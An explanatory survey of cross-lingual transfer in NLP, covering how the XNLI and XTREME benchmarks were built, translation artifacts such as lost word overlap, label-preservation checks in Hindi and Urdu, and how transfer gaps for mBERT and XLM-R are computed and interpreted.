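# Cross-lingual transfer as a test of distribution shift

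## What it means to train in one language and test in another

In cross-lingual transfer, a machine learning model applies a skill it learned in one language to another. Researchers train a model on a task with labelled examples in one language, nearly always English, and then measure how well it does the same task in languages for which it had no labelled examples. They do this partly to save money, because many tasks have plenty of labelled English text but hardly any in most other languages. The test also gives some idea of whether the model learned the task or only the English form of it, because changing the language changes almost everything on the surface of a text but can leave the content the same.

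### One pair of sentences

A common task for such tests is natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). In *XNLI*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) built a test set by hiring translators to put English pairs into 14 other languages. One Swahili pair has the premise "Ni silaha ya plastiki ya moja kwa moja inayopiga risasi" (roughly, "It is an automatic plastic weapon that fires bullets") and the hypothesis "Inadumu zaidi kuliko silaha ya chuma" (roughly, "It lasts longer than a metal weapon"). The label is neutral because the premise gives no information about how long the weapon lasts.

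Suppose a model has learned the task only from English pairs, such as the 392,702 used in *XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020), a suite of nine test tasks in 40 languages. English is then the source language, the language of the labelled training data. Swahili is a target language, one in which the model is tested without having had labelled training data. If the model labels the English pair correctly and the Swahili pair wrongly, the inference itself cannot explain the error, since both pairs require the same one.

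### What can shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data from which a model learned and the data on which someone tests or uses it. With $x$ for an input and $y$ for its label, the distribution of the data factors as

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x).$$

$p(x)$ describes which inputs occur, and $p(y \mid x)$ describes which answer is correct for a given input. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers, classifies shifts by which of these changes. In a covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same, so the inputs are new but the task is not. When $p(y \mid x)$ changes, the same input can have a different correct answer. The paper's example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review.

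Label frequencies can also change. This is easier to see when the joint distribution is factored the other way, as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, where $p(y)$ changes and $p(x \mid y)$ does not. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in the correct answer, while *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses it for a change in label frequencies, so it is safer to describe the change than to call it "label shift".

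Differences in label frequencies can distort comparisons between languages, as a collection of Reuters news shows. Local reporters wrote the stories in each language, so the mix of topics could vary. Schwenk and Li (2018), in *A Corpus for Multilingual Document Classification in Eight Languages*, found that government and social news made up 29.5% of the English single-topic stories, 60.2% of the French and 9.0% of the Spanish. In the smaller test sets that earlier researchers had drawn from the collection, corporate news accounted for under 2% of English and German items but 21.4% of French ones. Classifiers transferred between English and German with accuracy above 90%, but accuracy was below 80% between English and French and below 70% between English and Spanish. Schwenk and Li thought label frequencies were a more likely cause of these gaps than any greater difficulty of French and Spanish,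 and drew a new test set with equal numbers of each topic.

Translation goes further than balancing the topics. Let $c$ stand for the content of an item and $\ell$ for the language that expresses it, and assume that the right label depends on the content and not on the wording. Then

$$p_\ell(x,y) = \sum_c p_\ell(c)\; p_\ell(x \mid c)\; p_\ell(y \mid c).$$

A translated test set has the same contents in every language, which fixes $p_\ell(c)$. Its makers copy the labels from English, which fixes $p_\ell(y \mid c)$. Label frequencies follow from those two terms, so they match as well. Only $p_\ell(x \mid c)$ can vary, because the same content appears in different words, grammar and script. A translated test set therefore isolates this linguistic shift about as well as possible, provided that the translators keep the meaning.

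The same construction also excludes cultural shift, meaning differences between language communities in what people write about, know, assume or find acceptable. Conneau and colleagues acknowledge this, citing earlier work in which people judged the sentiment of Arabic sentences differently from that of their English translations, mostly for cultural reasons. A test set with copied labels cannot capture such differences. A translator's Swahili also differs somewhat from what a Swahili speaker would have written unprompted, so even the linguistic shift includes some effects of translation.

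A textbook remedy for covariate shift is to weight each training example by $q(x)/p(x)$, the ratio of its probability in the test data to its probability in the training data. This doesn't work when a model is trained on English and tested on Swahili, because Swahili sentences have practically zero probability in the English training set, and reweighting English sentences cannot produce them. Transfer must therefore depend on something outside the labelled data.

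### Why transfer is possible at all

A multilingual encoder is trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from unlabelled text in about 100 languages, typically by predicting words that the training procedure has hidden. In fine-tuning, it is trained further on labelled examples of one task, which may all be in one language, usually with a small extra layer on top that outputs the label.

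Two such models recur in this literature. The older is multilingual BERT (mBERT), a 12-layer network pretrained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages, with one vocabulary of word pieces shared across them. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) point out in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* that the model receives no marker for the language of a text, and that no part of its training explicitly pushes a sentence and its translation towards similar internal representations. The other model, XLM-R, is trained in a similar way on more than ten times as much text, taken from the web. According to *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), this text came from one snapshot of the CommonCrawl web archive for English and twelve for each other language, which increased the amount of text most for languages such as Burmese and Swahili.

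Those two languages have a low resource level, which means that little text and labelled data exist for them. Hu and colleagues use the number of Wikipedia articles in a language as a proxy for the amount of text. That amount matters in pretraining, since the XLM-R experiments suggested that a BERT model usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes of text to learn a language.

A model might transfer between languages such as English and German just by recognising the many names and word pieces they share. Pires and colleagues tested this with named entity recognition, the task of marking names of people, places and organisations, across 16 languages. They measured how many word pieces the names in the training and test languages shared. An English-only BERT's scores tracked this overlap and fell to almost nothing between languages with different scripts. mBERT's scores barely depended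 on the overlap, and stayed between 40 and 70 out of 100 for pairs with hardly any. In a second task, labelling parts of speech, mBERT fine-tuned only on Urdu reached 91% accuracy on Hindi, which is written in a different script. Spoken Hindi and Urdu are very close, so this is a favourable case for transfer, but the result does rule out matching by spelling.

They also examined the representations directly, using 5,000 English sentences and their German translations. They averaged the difference between the vector for each English sentence and the vector for its translation, added that average to each English vector, and searched for the nearest German sentence. It was the correct translation more than half the time in all but the lowest layers of the network. To a first approximation, then, the language of a sentence is a constant offset, and the rest of the vector represents something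 common to English and German. A classifier that learns from English labels to use the common part will also work on German.

The sharing is only partial. After fine-tuning on English, mBERT labelled parts of speech with 87.1% accuracy in Bulgarian but only 49.4% in Japanese. Pires and colleagues suspected word order, since English and Bulgarian put the verb before the object and Japanese puts it after. In line with this, models fine-tuned on a verb-before-object language averaged 81.6% on other languages of that type and 66.5% on verb-final languages. But models fine-tuned on a verb-final language averaged 64.2% on other verb-final languages, no better than the verb-before-object models did, so word order cannot fully explain the differences in accuracy.

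Nobody designed the common part, and the reason it forms is less certain than the fact that it does. Pires and colleagues guess that numbers, web addresses and other strings that occur in every language pull the words around them into a shared space. Another of their results shows how much performance depends on the unlabelled pretraining text. On sentences that mix Hindi and English, a model with labelled training data in both languages scored 86.6% when the Hindi words were written in their usual script and 50.4% when they were written in Latin letters, a form that its pretraining text did not cover.

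In more recent work, linguistic similarity between the source and target languages did not predict how well transfer worked. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) tested six language models on seven tasks, using examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, and found that the alignment of the two languages inside the model was a better predictor. The target language was itself the best source in only about 24% of cases. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that English is often not the best source either, but use it because the labelled data are in English. *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) criticises this default as one that researchers had never systematically vetted.

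### What "zero-shot" means

Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer means training a model on a task in a source language and testing it in a target language, without using any labelled examples in the target language. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2023) gives the example of pretraining a model on web text that includes English and Japanese, fine-tuning it on English reviews, and applying it to Japanese reviews. This is zero-shot because the training data includes no labelled Japanese reviews, even though the pretraining text includes plenty of Japanese.

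Schwenk and Li used a stricter definition of "zero-shot", reserving the term for cases with no target-language resources of any kind, labelled or unlabelled. Their own baselines met this definition only for the classifier itself, because the word and sentence representations it used came from aligned or parallel text that included the target languages. Confusingly, people who work with large language models also say "zero-shot" for a prompt that contains no worked examples, whatever its language.

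The cross-lingual sense applies only loosely to those models, because their training data contain many languages and developers rarely publish how much task-specific material each language contributed. A Swahili question may therefore be new to the model, or may closely resemble something in its training data. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) admit in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* that training and test data can't be cleanly separated for these models, but they still treat English as the source language for two of their three benchmarks, which test reasoning and conceptual knowledge. Experiments of this sort fall under what Hupkes and colleagues call "assumed shift", in which researchers presume a difference between training and test data without verifying it or grounding it in earlier work, sometimes because they have no access to the training data.

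One way to get a definite source language is to ask about facts recorded in only one language. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, use questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in a single language. When asked in Hindi what year the organisation Kreeda Bharti was established, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 1992, but it was often wrong when asked in Hebrew. Piratla and colleagues regard the Hindi prompt as roughly within the training distribution and the Hebrew one as outside it. This division is only approximate, since the fact may well appear in another language elsewhere on the web.

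### Language beside other natural shifts

Much research on distribution shift concerns changes such as a new hospital for a model that reads X-rays, or a new camera for one that recognises animals. A change of language resembles these in that the grammar of Swahili, for example, was not designed to make a classifier fail, unlike the inputs in an adversarial test set. A drop in score is thus evidence about conditions that real users create. Under Hupkes and colleagues' scheme, though, a test counts as a natural shift only if every text in it occurs naturally, and a translated test set is partly manufactured.

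What language offers and the hospital does not is matched items. A second hospital has other patients, other machines and other rates of disease, and no one can send the first hospital's patients back in time to be scanned at the second. With a parallel test set, whose items are translations of one another, a researcher can check item by item whether a correct answer in English survives in Swahili. The possible shifts are also known in advance. Hu and colleagues put the number of languages at about 6,900, a long list but a finite one, whereas no list exists of the cameras that someone will build next year. (Dialects and registers make the list less tidy than it looks.)

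The analogy also fails because a multilingual model has usually been pretrained on unlabelled text in the target language, while an X-ray model may have had no data from the new hospital. Success across languages is therefore weak evidence that a model would cope with a shift its training had not prepared it for.

### The transfer gap, and the question about safety

The transfer gap is the score on the English test set minus the average score on the other languages. A gap of zero means perfect transfer. The gap is easiest to interpret when the test sets are parallel. Comparing models by their gaps requires care, because English and target-language scores tend to rise together.

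Cross-lingual transfer also matters for the safety of deployed language models, which are trained to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful output. If most of the safety training examples are in English, then every other language is a target language, and it is an open question whether a model that refuses a request in English will refuse the same request in Swahili.

A small transfer gap on natural language inference or question answering would not settle whether safety training transfers. Poor transfer on those tasks produces wrong answers, whereas safety depends on how well both the ability to understand and fulfil a request and the disposition to refuse it carry over. The danger arises when the ability transfers better than the disposition. A model with very poor Swahili may be harmless in Swahili simply because it is useless to everyone. The distinction between kinds of shift also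 matters here, because a translated set of harmful requests tests whether refusal survives a change of wording but leaves out requests that are harmful, or acceptable, only in a particular community.

Cause is harder to establish with commercial models than in the classic experiments. When researchers fine-tune an encoder only on English data, they know that any labelled knowledge of the task came from English. The 2023 study of bias in sentiment analysis used the zero-shot design so that any causal link between multilingual training and the transfer of bias would be visible. Outsiders seldom know which languages a commercial model's safety data covered. A refusal in Swahili may therefore come from English transfer or from Swahili examples in the training data, and outsiders cannot determine which by testing the finished model alone.

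## Translating a test set: XNLI

The Swahili pair about the plastic weapon comes from XNLI, which has become a standard test of cross-lingual transfer. Later work found that the process of translating the items from English lowers scores, and that some of the loss researchers had attributed to a change of language occurs even when the language stays the same.

### From English sentences to 112,500 pairs

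In natural language inference, the label depends on whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. *Myanmar XNLI* (Htet and Dras, 2025) illustrates this with the premise "You don't have to stay there." It entails "You can leave", which must be true if the premise is. It contradicts "You need to stay in that exact spot!" The hypothesis "You can go home if you want to" is neutral, since a person may be free to leave one place without being free to go home. Some readers would call that last pair an entailment, and such disagreements limit how well anyone can check the labels.

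Conneau and colleagues started with new English items, taking 250 sentences from each of ten sources, including telephone conversations, government documents, letters and the novel *Captain Blood*. For each of these premises, crowd workers wrote three hypotheses, one per label, for a total of 250 × 10 × 3 = 7,500 pairs. Four other workers then labelled each pair. At least three of the five labels agreed for 93% of the pairs, and the other 7% stayed in the data with a special mark.

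The XNLI paper describes the gold label, the answer that counts as correct, as the majority vote. In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) found that the gold label in the released files is instead the one the first worker intended, so the relabelling has no effect on scores.

The 14 professional translations bring the total to 112,500 pairs, with 2,490 development items and 5,010 test items in each language. The translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately so that they would not give a hypothesis context that the English lacked.

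Conneau and colleagues translated English examples instead of paying people to write new hypotheses in each language. They worried that speakers of different languages would interpret the writing instructions slightly differently, making the items differ for reasons unrelated to any model. Translation also let them keep the English-speaking workers they already trusted instead of training a new pool for each language. Each premise can also be paired with its hypothesis in any of the 15 languages, so a researcher can ask whether an Urdu premise entails a Bulgarian hypothesis. This gives more than 1.5 million possible pairings, which the 2018 paper did not use.

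### Whether the labels survived

Copying the English labels is safe only if the translation preserves the relation between the two sentences. Conneau and colleagues found one failure by hand. An English hypothesis used "upright" where the premise had "standing", and the Chinese translator wrote "sitting upright", which turned an entailment into a contradiction. Because this case was hard to find, they inferred that such cases were rare.

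They also asked two bilingual annotators to label 100 items in English and 100 different items in French. The annotators recovered the English consensus label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French, and the paper concludes that translation preserved the meaning. But with 100 items per language, the 95% confidence interval for the two-point difference runs from roughly 8 points in favour of French to 12 points in favour of English. The check can't rule out a serious loss of meaning even in French, and it covers only one of the 14 languages. *KorNLI and KorSTS* (2020), which describes a Korean dataset made in the same way, nonetheless cites the French figure as reassurance about its own copied labels.

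In *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024) repeated the check with native speakers of Hindi and Urdu on 200 items per language. The percentages are the share of labels that annotators recovered.

| Check | Translated language | English text | Translated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conneau and colleagues | French | 85% | 83% |
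| Agrawal and colleagues | Hindi | 90.5% | 66.5% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Urdu | 90.5% | 60% |

Losses of 24 and 30 points on 200 items are too large to be sampling error. The annotators might explain them, because different people labelled each language, and they agreed with one another less in Hindi and Urdu than in English. To separate the effect of the annotators from that of the professional translations, Agrawal and colleagues also had annotators label Google's machine translations of English items. Recovery rose to 80% in Hindi and 71% in Urdu, so the professional translations caused a good part of the loss. Both figures are still well below 90.5%, and the remaining gap must come from the annotators or from errors in the machine translation.

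Some translation errors change the meaning of an item. One English premise describes "a pretty scary day", and the hypothesis, "It was a relaxing day", contradicts it. The Urdu premise uses "khoobsoorat", which means pretty in the sense of beautiful, so a model that reads the Urdu correctly will answer "neutral" and be marked wrong. In a Hindi item, "they were done speaking" became "they were speaking", which reverses the meaning. A low score in Urdu may therefore reflect bad Urdu in the test, but it is counted entirely as model error in the published transfer gap.

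### The 2018 baselines

Conneau and colleagues tested methods that predate pretrained multilingual encoders. Their main models used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions and produces a vector for it. A classifier compared the vectors of the premise and the hypothesis. In translate-train, they machine-translated the English training data into the target language and trained a model on the result. In translate-test, they machine-translated the test items into English and gave them to the English model.

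The alternative to machine translation was to train an encoder for each target language to imitate the English one. For an English sentence with vector $x$ and its translation with vector $y$, the training minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = d(x,y) - \lambda\,\big(d(x_c,y) + d(x,y_c)\big),$$

where $d$ is Euclidean distance and $x_c$ and $y_c$ are vectors of unrelated sentences drawn at random. The first term pulls the translations together and the second pushes unrelated sentences apart. A value of 0.25 for $\lambda$ worked best. Once the two encoders agreed, the English classifier could read the output of either.

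Translate-test gave the best result in all 14 languages. The strongest English model scored 73.7%, compared with about 33% for guessing. In French, translate-test scored 70.4%, translate-train 68.3% and the aligned encoder 67.7%. In Swahili, the scores were 61.8%, 58.2% and 55.7%. The comparison favoured translation because the translation systems were trained on far more text than the 42,000 sentence pairs available for aligning Swahili. XLM-R and similar models have since beaten all these scores. The paper speculated that even the best-translated languages stayed three points below English because translation might change the style of the text or introduce artifacts, making the test data less like the training data.

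### A translation effect that looks like a language effect

Artetxe and colleagues investigated that possibility two years later. A translation artifact is a pattern that translation adds to or removes from a text and that changes a model's score. The artifact they studied involved word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise.

Translating a premise and its hypothesis separately can reduce the number of words they share. In an invented English example, the premise is "The committee turned down the request for a new boat" and the hypothesis is "The committee turned down a request." The label is entailment, and all six words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. A translator might render the premise in Spanish as "El comité rechazó la solicitud de un barco nuevo" and, working separately, the hypothesis as "La comisión denegó una petición." Both translations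 are acceptable and the premise still entails the hypothesis, but only one of the hypothesis's five words, "la", now occurs in the premise.

Earlier research had shown that models trained on English inference data use word overlap as a shortcut, tending to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. If translation removes the shared words, such a model should predict entailment too rarely. XLM-R, trained on the original English data, predicted entailment for 32.4% of the English development items, close to the true share of 33.3%, but for only 27.0% on average in the other languages. The model labelled most of the missing entailments "neutral" instead.

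To measure how much this lowers accuracy, Artetxe and colleagues made the training data resemble the test data. They machine-translated every English training sentence into Finnish or Spanish and back into English, translating premises and hypotheses separately and keeping the number of examples the same. Training on the version that had gone through Finnish raised XLM-R's average on the XNLI development set from 81.0% to 83.2%. Training on the Finnish translation itself gave 83.4%, even though Finnish is not one of XNLI's languages, so training on translated text evidently mattered more than training on English.

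But all the non-English items in XNLI are translations, so these results alone cannot separate the effect of translation from that of language. Artetxe and colleagues therefore built a test translated in the other direction. Native speakers wrote 2,490 items in Spanish, with premises from five Spanish websites, and professionals translated them into English. XLM-R's accuracy on the two tests was as follows:

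| Test items | Trained on original English | Trained on back-translated English (via Finnish) |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI, English (original) | 90.5% | 89.7% |
| XNLI, Spanish (translated) | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| New set, Spanish (original) | 81.0% | 80.8% |
| New set, English (translated) | 77.5% | 78.8% |

Training on back-translated data improves scores on the translated items in both languages, but not on the original items in either. The differences are only about a point, but RoBERTa, an English-only model, showed the same pattern on the new set's English translations, rising from 78.7% to 80.5%. The first column shows a larger difference. A model that learned the task from English scored 3.5 points higher in Spanish than in English, because the English items were the translations. A transfer gap computed as the English score minus the Spanish score would be negative on these items and would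 overstate how well the model transfers.

A diagnostic test in English supports the overlap explanation. Training XLM-R on back-translated data raised its score from 67.3% to 76.7% on items where word overlap is misleading, but lowered it from 78.4% to 60.6% on items that depend on antonyms. The gain on XNLI therefore comes from a better match with the test rather than from better inference in general.

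For their final results, Artetxe and colleagues combined the altered training data with a correction that shifts the model's predictions until each label has its true frequency. On the XNLI test set, this beat the best earlier translate-test result by 4.3 points (82.1% against 77.8%) and the best earlier zero-shot result by 2.8 points (82.9% against 80.1%). The altered training data account for 3.7 and 2.3 of those points, respectively. From their scores, the zero-shot transfer gap works out to 6.2 points, compared with 9.4 for the earlier XLM-R result. About a third of the gap that had seemed due to language thus disappeared without the model learning any more Swahili or Thai.

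It is debatable whether the translations are at fault. Artetxe and colleagues point out that the high overlap in the English originals could equally be called the artifact, since it lets models find entailments without reasoning. On that view, the English score is too high and the translated scores are more accurate, but the size of the gap between them is unreliable on either view.

### Building a translated test set

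Results from question answering suggest a remedy. In two multilingual tests, XQuAD and MLQA, translators saw the passage or sentence containing the answer when they translated the question, and training on back-translated data made little or no difference to zero-shot scores. Artetxe and colleagues therefore recommend translating whole documents when working from English. For inference items, this means giving the premise and hypothesis to the same translator together, so that a word repeated in the English can stay the same word in the translation. The concern about added context raised in XNLI still applies, and withholding the label is a sensible precaution because translators are then not given an answer to make clearer.

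A test builder can also have people write items in each language. For Basque, *XNLIeu* (2024) provides a machine translation of XNLI, a hand-corrected version of that translation, and a separate test set written in Basque from scratch. Original items are also better for testing local knowledge, since *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) found that scores on a translated exam did not significantly improve predictions of how well models know facts about Sweden.

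Annotators who have not seen the English should recheck the labels in every language. Checking about 400 items per language would narrow the margin of error on a difference from English to five points, from ten in the 2018 check. This is necessary even when translators are careful, because differences between languages can force a change in meaning. *KorNLI and KorSTS* gives an example in which "the man" in a hypothesis became a Korean word that is specifically male, so the label "entailment" no longer held. Correcting translations can also improve accuracy. When Htet and Dras added Myanmar (Burmese) to XNLI, having experts repair their volunteers' translations helped about as much as their best method for enlarging the training data.

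Translation errors still affect today's language models. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied machine-translated exam and maths questions in European languages. Models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer a question correctly if it had at least one translation error, after controlling for whether they could solve the English version. This is a correlation, but it held for each of the four language models used to mark the errors. Removing the estimated effect hardly changed the ranking of the tested models, so a machine-translated test may still be useful for comparing models even where it exaggerates the gap between languages.

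To control for the effects of translation, the test builder can translate the English items into the target language and back, then score the model on the result. Any drop from the original English must come from translation, because the test is still in English. Agrawal and colleagues did this with an XLM-R model, which scored 89.2% on the original English, 86.1% on English translated into Urdu and back, 82.9% on a machine translation into Urdu, and 75.6% on XNLI's professional Urdu translation.

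Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the average transfer gap shrinks from 7 points to 2.7 when back-translated items replace the human translations. This conclusion is too strong, because a score on English text doesn't measure how well a model reads Urdu. The 7.3-point difference in score between the two Urdu versions is better evidence that XNLI understates how well the model reads Urdu. However, machine translation is usually more literal, and may make the items easier by preserving word overlap between premise and hypothesis.

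*The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (Lin, Liu and Li, 2026) describes weaknesses in this control for English and Chinese. Translating back into English adds errors, and it can also produce grammatical but unnatural English that lowers scores for a separate reason. Scores dropped by an average of 2.2 points across GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 4.4. Without GPT-5.4 mini, whose answers were often hard to parse, the interval included zero. The study used about 300 items, and a test builder who expects an effect of this size will need considerably more.

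## Combining tasks into a suite: XTREME and XTREME-R

A model can score well on a single task by using shortcuts, such as word overlap in XNLI. Hu and colleagues also note that the English collection behind XNLI contains superficial cues that models can exploit, and that a classifier can sort the Reuters stories by topic just by matching keywords. They built XTREME so that researchers could test the same multilingual model on nine tasks in 40 languages. Results on one task were poor predictors of results on the others. XLM-R's XNLI scores outside English ranged from 71.2% in Swahili to 83.7% in Spanish, while its named entity recognition scores ranged from 1.3 out of 100 in Thai to 84.0 in Dutch.

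### Nine tasks in 40 languages

The tasks fall into four groups, including structured prediction, in which the model labels each word of a sentence, and retrieval, in which it searches a collection of sentences for the translation of a given sentence.

| Group | Task | What the model must do | Languages | Where the test items come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | XNLI | Judge whether one sentence entails another | 15 | Translation from English |
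| Classification | PAWS-X | Judge whether two sentences are paraphrases | 7 | Translation from English |
| Structured prediction | POS | Label parts of speech | 33 | Independent annotation |
| Structured prediction | NER | Mark names of people, places and organisations | 40 | Independent, automatic annotation |
| Question answering | XQuAD | Find the answer in a passage | 11 | Translation from English |
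| Question answering | MLQA | Find the answer in a passage | 7 | Translated questions on local Wikipedia text |
| Question answering | TyDiQA-GoldP | Find the answer in a passage | 9 | Independent annotation |
| Retrieval | BUCC | Find a sentence's translation | 5 | Existing sentence pairs |
| Retrieval | Tatoeba | Find a sentence's translation | Over 30 | Existing sentence pairs |

Hu and colleagues wanted tasks on which models still did worse than people, and a mix that tested transfer at the level of words, phrases and sentences. Training a model for each task had to take less than a day on a single graphics processor, so that groups with little money could take part. The licence had to allow others to reuse and redistribute the data. They also preferred tasks that covered many languages.

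Hu and colleagues drew the languages from the 100 largest Wikipedias to ensure enough text for pretraining. Nineteen appeared in at least three of the datasets, and most of these were Indo-European or major world languages. For balance, they added 21 languages from less represented families, with two per family where possible. Of the 40 languages, 38 belong to 12 families. Hu and colleagues count the other two, Basque and Korean, as isolates (languages with no known relatives).

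Coverage is uneven, though. German and Chinese appear in eight of the nine tasks, while Burmese appears only in named entity recognition and so has very little influence on a model's overall score. The selection rule also leaves out the thousands of languages with even less text.

The procedure is zero-shot, and researchers choose a model's settings on English validation data. For retrieval, the 2020 paper used no fine-tuning and compared the vectors that the pretrained model produced for each sentence.

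### Working out the transfer gap

XLM-R's published XNLI score is 79.2%, and its transfer gap is 10.2 points. The 79.2% is an average over all 15 languages, including English, so it is slightly too high as a measure of zero-shot performance. With $E$ for the English score, $A$ for the average over $n$ languages and $G$ for the gap,

$$A = \frac{E + (n-1)(E-G)}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E = A + \frac{n-1}{n}\,G.$$

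Here $E = 79.2 + \tfrac{14}{15}\times 10.2 \approx 88.7$, and the other 14 languages average $88.7 - 10.2 = 78.5$. Subtracting the published average from the English score would give 9.5 instead of 10.2. The error is larger for tasks that cover fewer languages, because English makes up more of their average.

The published gaps for mBERT and XLM-R are below. The gaps for question answering are based on exact match, the percentage of answers that are identical to the reference answer.

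| Task | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 16.5 | 10.2 |
| PAWS-X | 14.1 | 12.4 |
| XQuAD | 25.0 | 16.3 |
| MLQA | 27.5 | 19.1 |
| TyDiQA-GoldP | 22.2 | 13.3 |
| **Average of these five** | **21.1** | **14.3** |
| POS | 25.5 | 24.3 |
| NER | 23.6 | 19.8 |

The 12.4-point gap for XLM-R on PAWS-X seems to be wrong. Its scores in the same paper are 94.7% in English and 85.0% on average in the other six languages, a gap of 9.7 points. The five-task average would then be 13.7.

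Hu and colleagues warn that scores are not directly comparable across languages for POS, NER, MLQA and TyDiQA-GoldP, because each language has different test items. On TyDiQA-GoldP, for example, XLM-R scored higher in Indonesian than in English, even though all its labelled training examples were in English. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Indonesian Wikipedia passages may be less complex. MLQA's questions are translations, but its test items still differ because its creators used passages that already existed in both English and the other language, and they did not find the same passages for every language.

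Only XNLI, PAWS-X and XQuAD have matched items. On these three tasks, the average published gap fell from 18.5 points for mBERT to 13.0 for XLM-R, so the improvement does not depend on mismatched test sets. On TyDiQA-GoldP, the gap narrowed by 8.9 points, but mostly because XLM-R scored 6.8 points lower than mBERT in English. Its average in the other languages was only 2 points higher.

Even the matched items have the translation problems found in XNLI. Hu and colleagues created diagnostic items by machine-translating the English XNLI and XQuAD items into the remaining languages of the suite. To check that such items were usable, they also machine-translated the English items into languages that already had professional translations. On XNLI, mBERT scored an average of 2.4 points higher on the machine translations than on the professional ones, and in Urdu it scored 64.5% against 57.2%. Agrawal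 and colleagues later found the same 7.3-point difference in Urdu for XLM-R, which makes it less likely that either result was peculiar to one model or one translation system.

### Why tagging hardly improved

XLM-R was pretrained on much more text, but it narrowed the gap in part-of-speech tagging by only 1.2 points. Hu and colleagues investigated grammatical differences as a possible cause. All the languages share the same 17 tags, but differences in word order and other grammar can produce tag sequences that never occur in the English training data.

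They took runs of three tags from the development data in each language and separated those that occurred in the English training data from those that did not. mBERT's accuracy was as follows:

| | Run seen in English training data | Run not seen |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90.3% | 63.0% |
| Average of the other languages | 50.6% | 12.1% |
| Difference | 39.7 | 50.9 |

Accuracy on unseen runs was zero in Chinese, Japanese, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu. The paper concludes that models struggle to transfer to the syntax of other languages.

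However, new tag sequences can explain only part of the loss. Even on sequences it had seen in training, mBERT was 39.7 points worse outside English. Unfamiliar sequences widened that gap by about 11 points, or by only 5.5 when the sequences were four tags long. The analysis covers only mBERT, so it does not directly show why XLM-R's extra text made so little difference.

Two other results suggest that mBERT's encoder contains most of the information that tagging requires, but that the tagger does not learn from English labels how to use it in other languages. The amount of Wikipedia text in a language predicts mBERT's tagging scores much less well than its scores on most other tasks, and fine-tuning on just 1,000 labelled examples in the target language raises its average tagging score from 71.5 to 87.6.

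For named entity recognition, the equivalent question is whether the model can recognise names that were absent from the English training data. In Swahili, mBERT correctly labelled 96.3% of the names it had seen in training, but only 66.6% of the others. Names that recur across languages tend to be short, frequent and in Latin script, which might make them easier anyway. However, mBERT's accuracy on Swahili names with any one of these properties was at least 26 points lower than on the names seen in training. In Indonesian, the gap between seen and unseen names was even larger, at 31.5 points, but accuracy on short names was within 4 points of accuracy on seen ones. Unfamiliarity therefore explains the Swahili gap convincingly, but it is doubtful that it explains the Indonesian one.

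### How often the answer changes with the language

Because XNLI's items match across languages, Hu and colleagues could check whether mBERT answered the same item consistently. Of the development items it labelled correctly in English, it labelled 71.8% correctly in another language on average. On those it got wrong in English, its accuracy in the other language was close to chance. Overall, its predictions in English and the other language were consistent for 68.3% of items.

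The transfer gap understates this disagreement. mBERT's English accuracy on the test set was 80.8%. If it loses 28.2% of its correct answers when the language changes, its accuracy falls by $0.808 \times 28.2 \approx 22.8$ points. It also gets about a third of the other 19.2% right, which adds back 6.4 points. The net loss is 16.4 points, just below the published gap of 16.5. So more than a fifth of all items go from right to wrong, and lucky guesses partly offset the loss. Bad translations will cause some of those changes, as the Urdu and Hindi checks showed.

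In languages other than English, mBERT correctly answered about 60% of the XQuAD questions it had got right in English and about 20% of those it had got wrong. Guessing is unlikely to explain the 20%, because it would rarely find the right words in a passage, so some questions seem to be easier for the model in another language.

### Distance to human performance

Comparing a model with human performance measures something different from the transfer gap, since a model that was equally bad in every language would have no transfer gap but would still be far below human performance. For XNLI, the human estimate is 92.8%, taken from people who labelled the English data. XLM-R scored 88.7% in English and 78.5% in the other languages, so outside English it was 14.3 points below the human estimate. It was already 4.1 points below in English, and the transfer gap accounted for the other 10.2.

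When Hu and colleagues released XTREME, its best baseline, XLM-R, scored roughly 25 points below human performance on average. Within a year, the gap had narrowed to under 12 points. In *XTREME-R*, Ruder, Constant and colleagues (2021) examined the suite's public leaderboard as of 15 April 2021 to find out where the progress had come from.

Ruder and colleagues report that the average XTREME score had risen from 55.8 to 81.4. The starting figure seems to be the score of XLM, an older model that averaged 55.7 in the 2020 paper. The rise was 13.2 points when measured from XLM-R's 68.2. Much of the improvement came from retrieval, where scores went from 47.7 for mBERT to 92.7 for VECO, a newer model. They describe the gains in question answering and structured prediction as slight, and tagging scores as largely unchanged.

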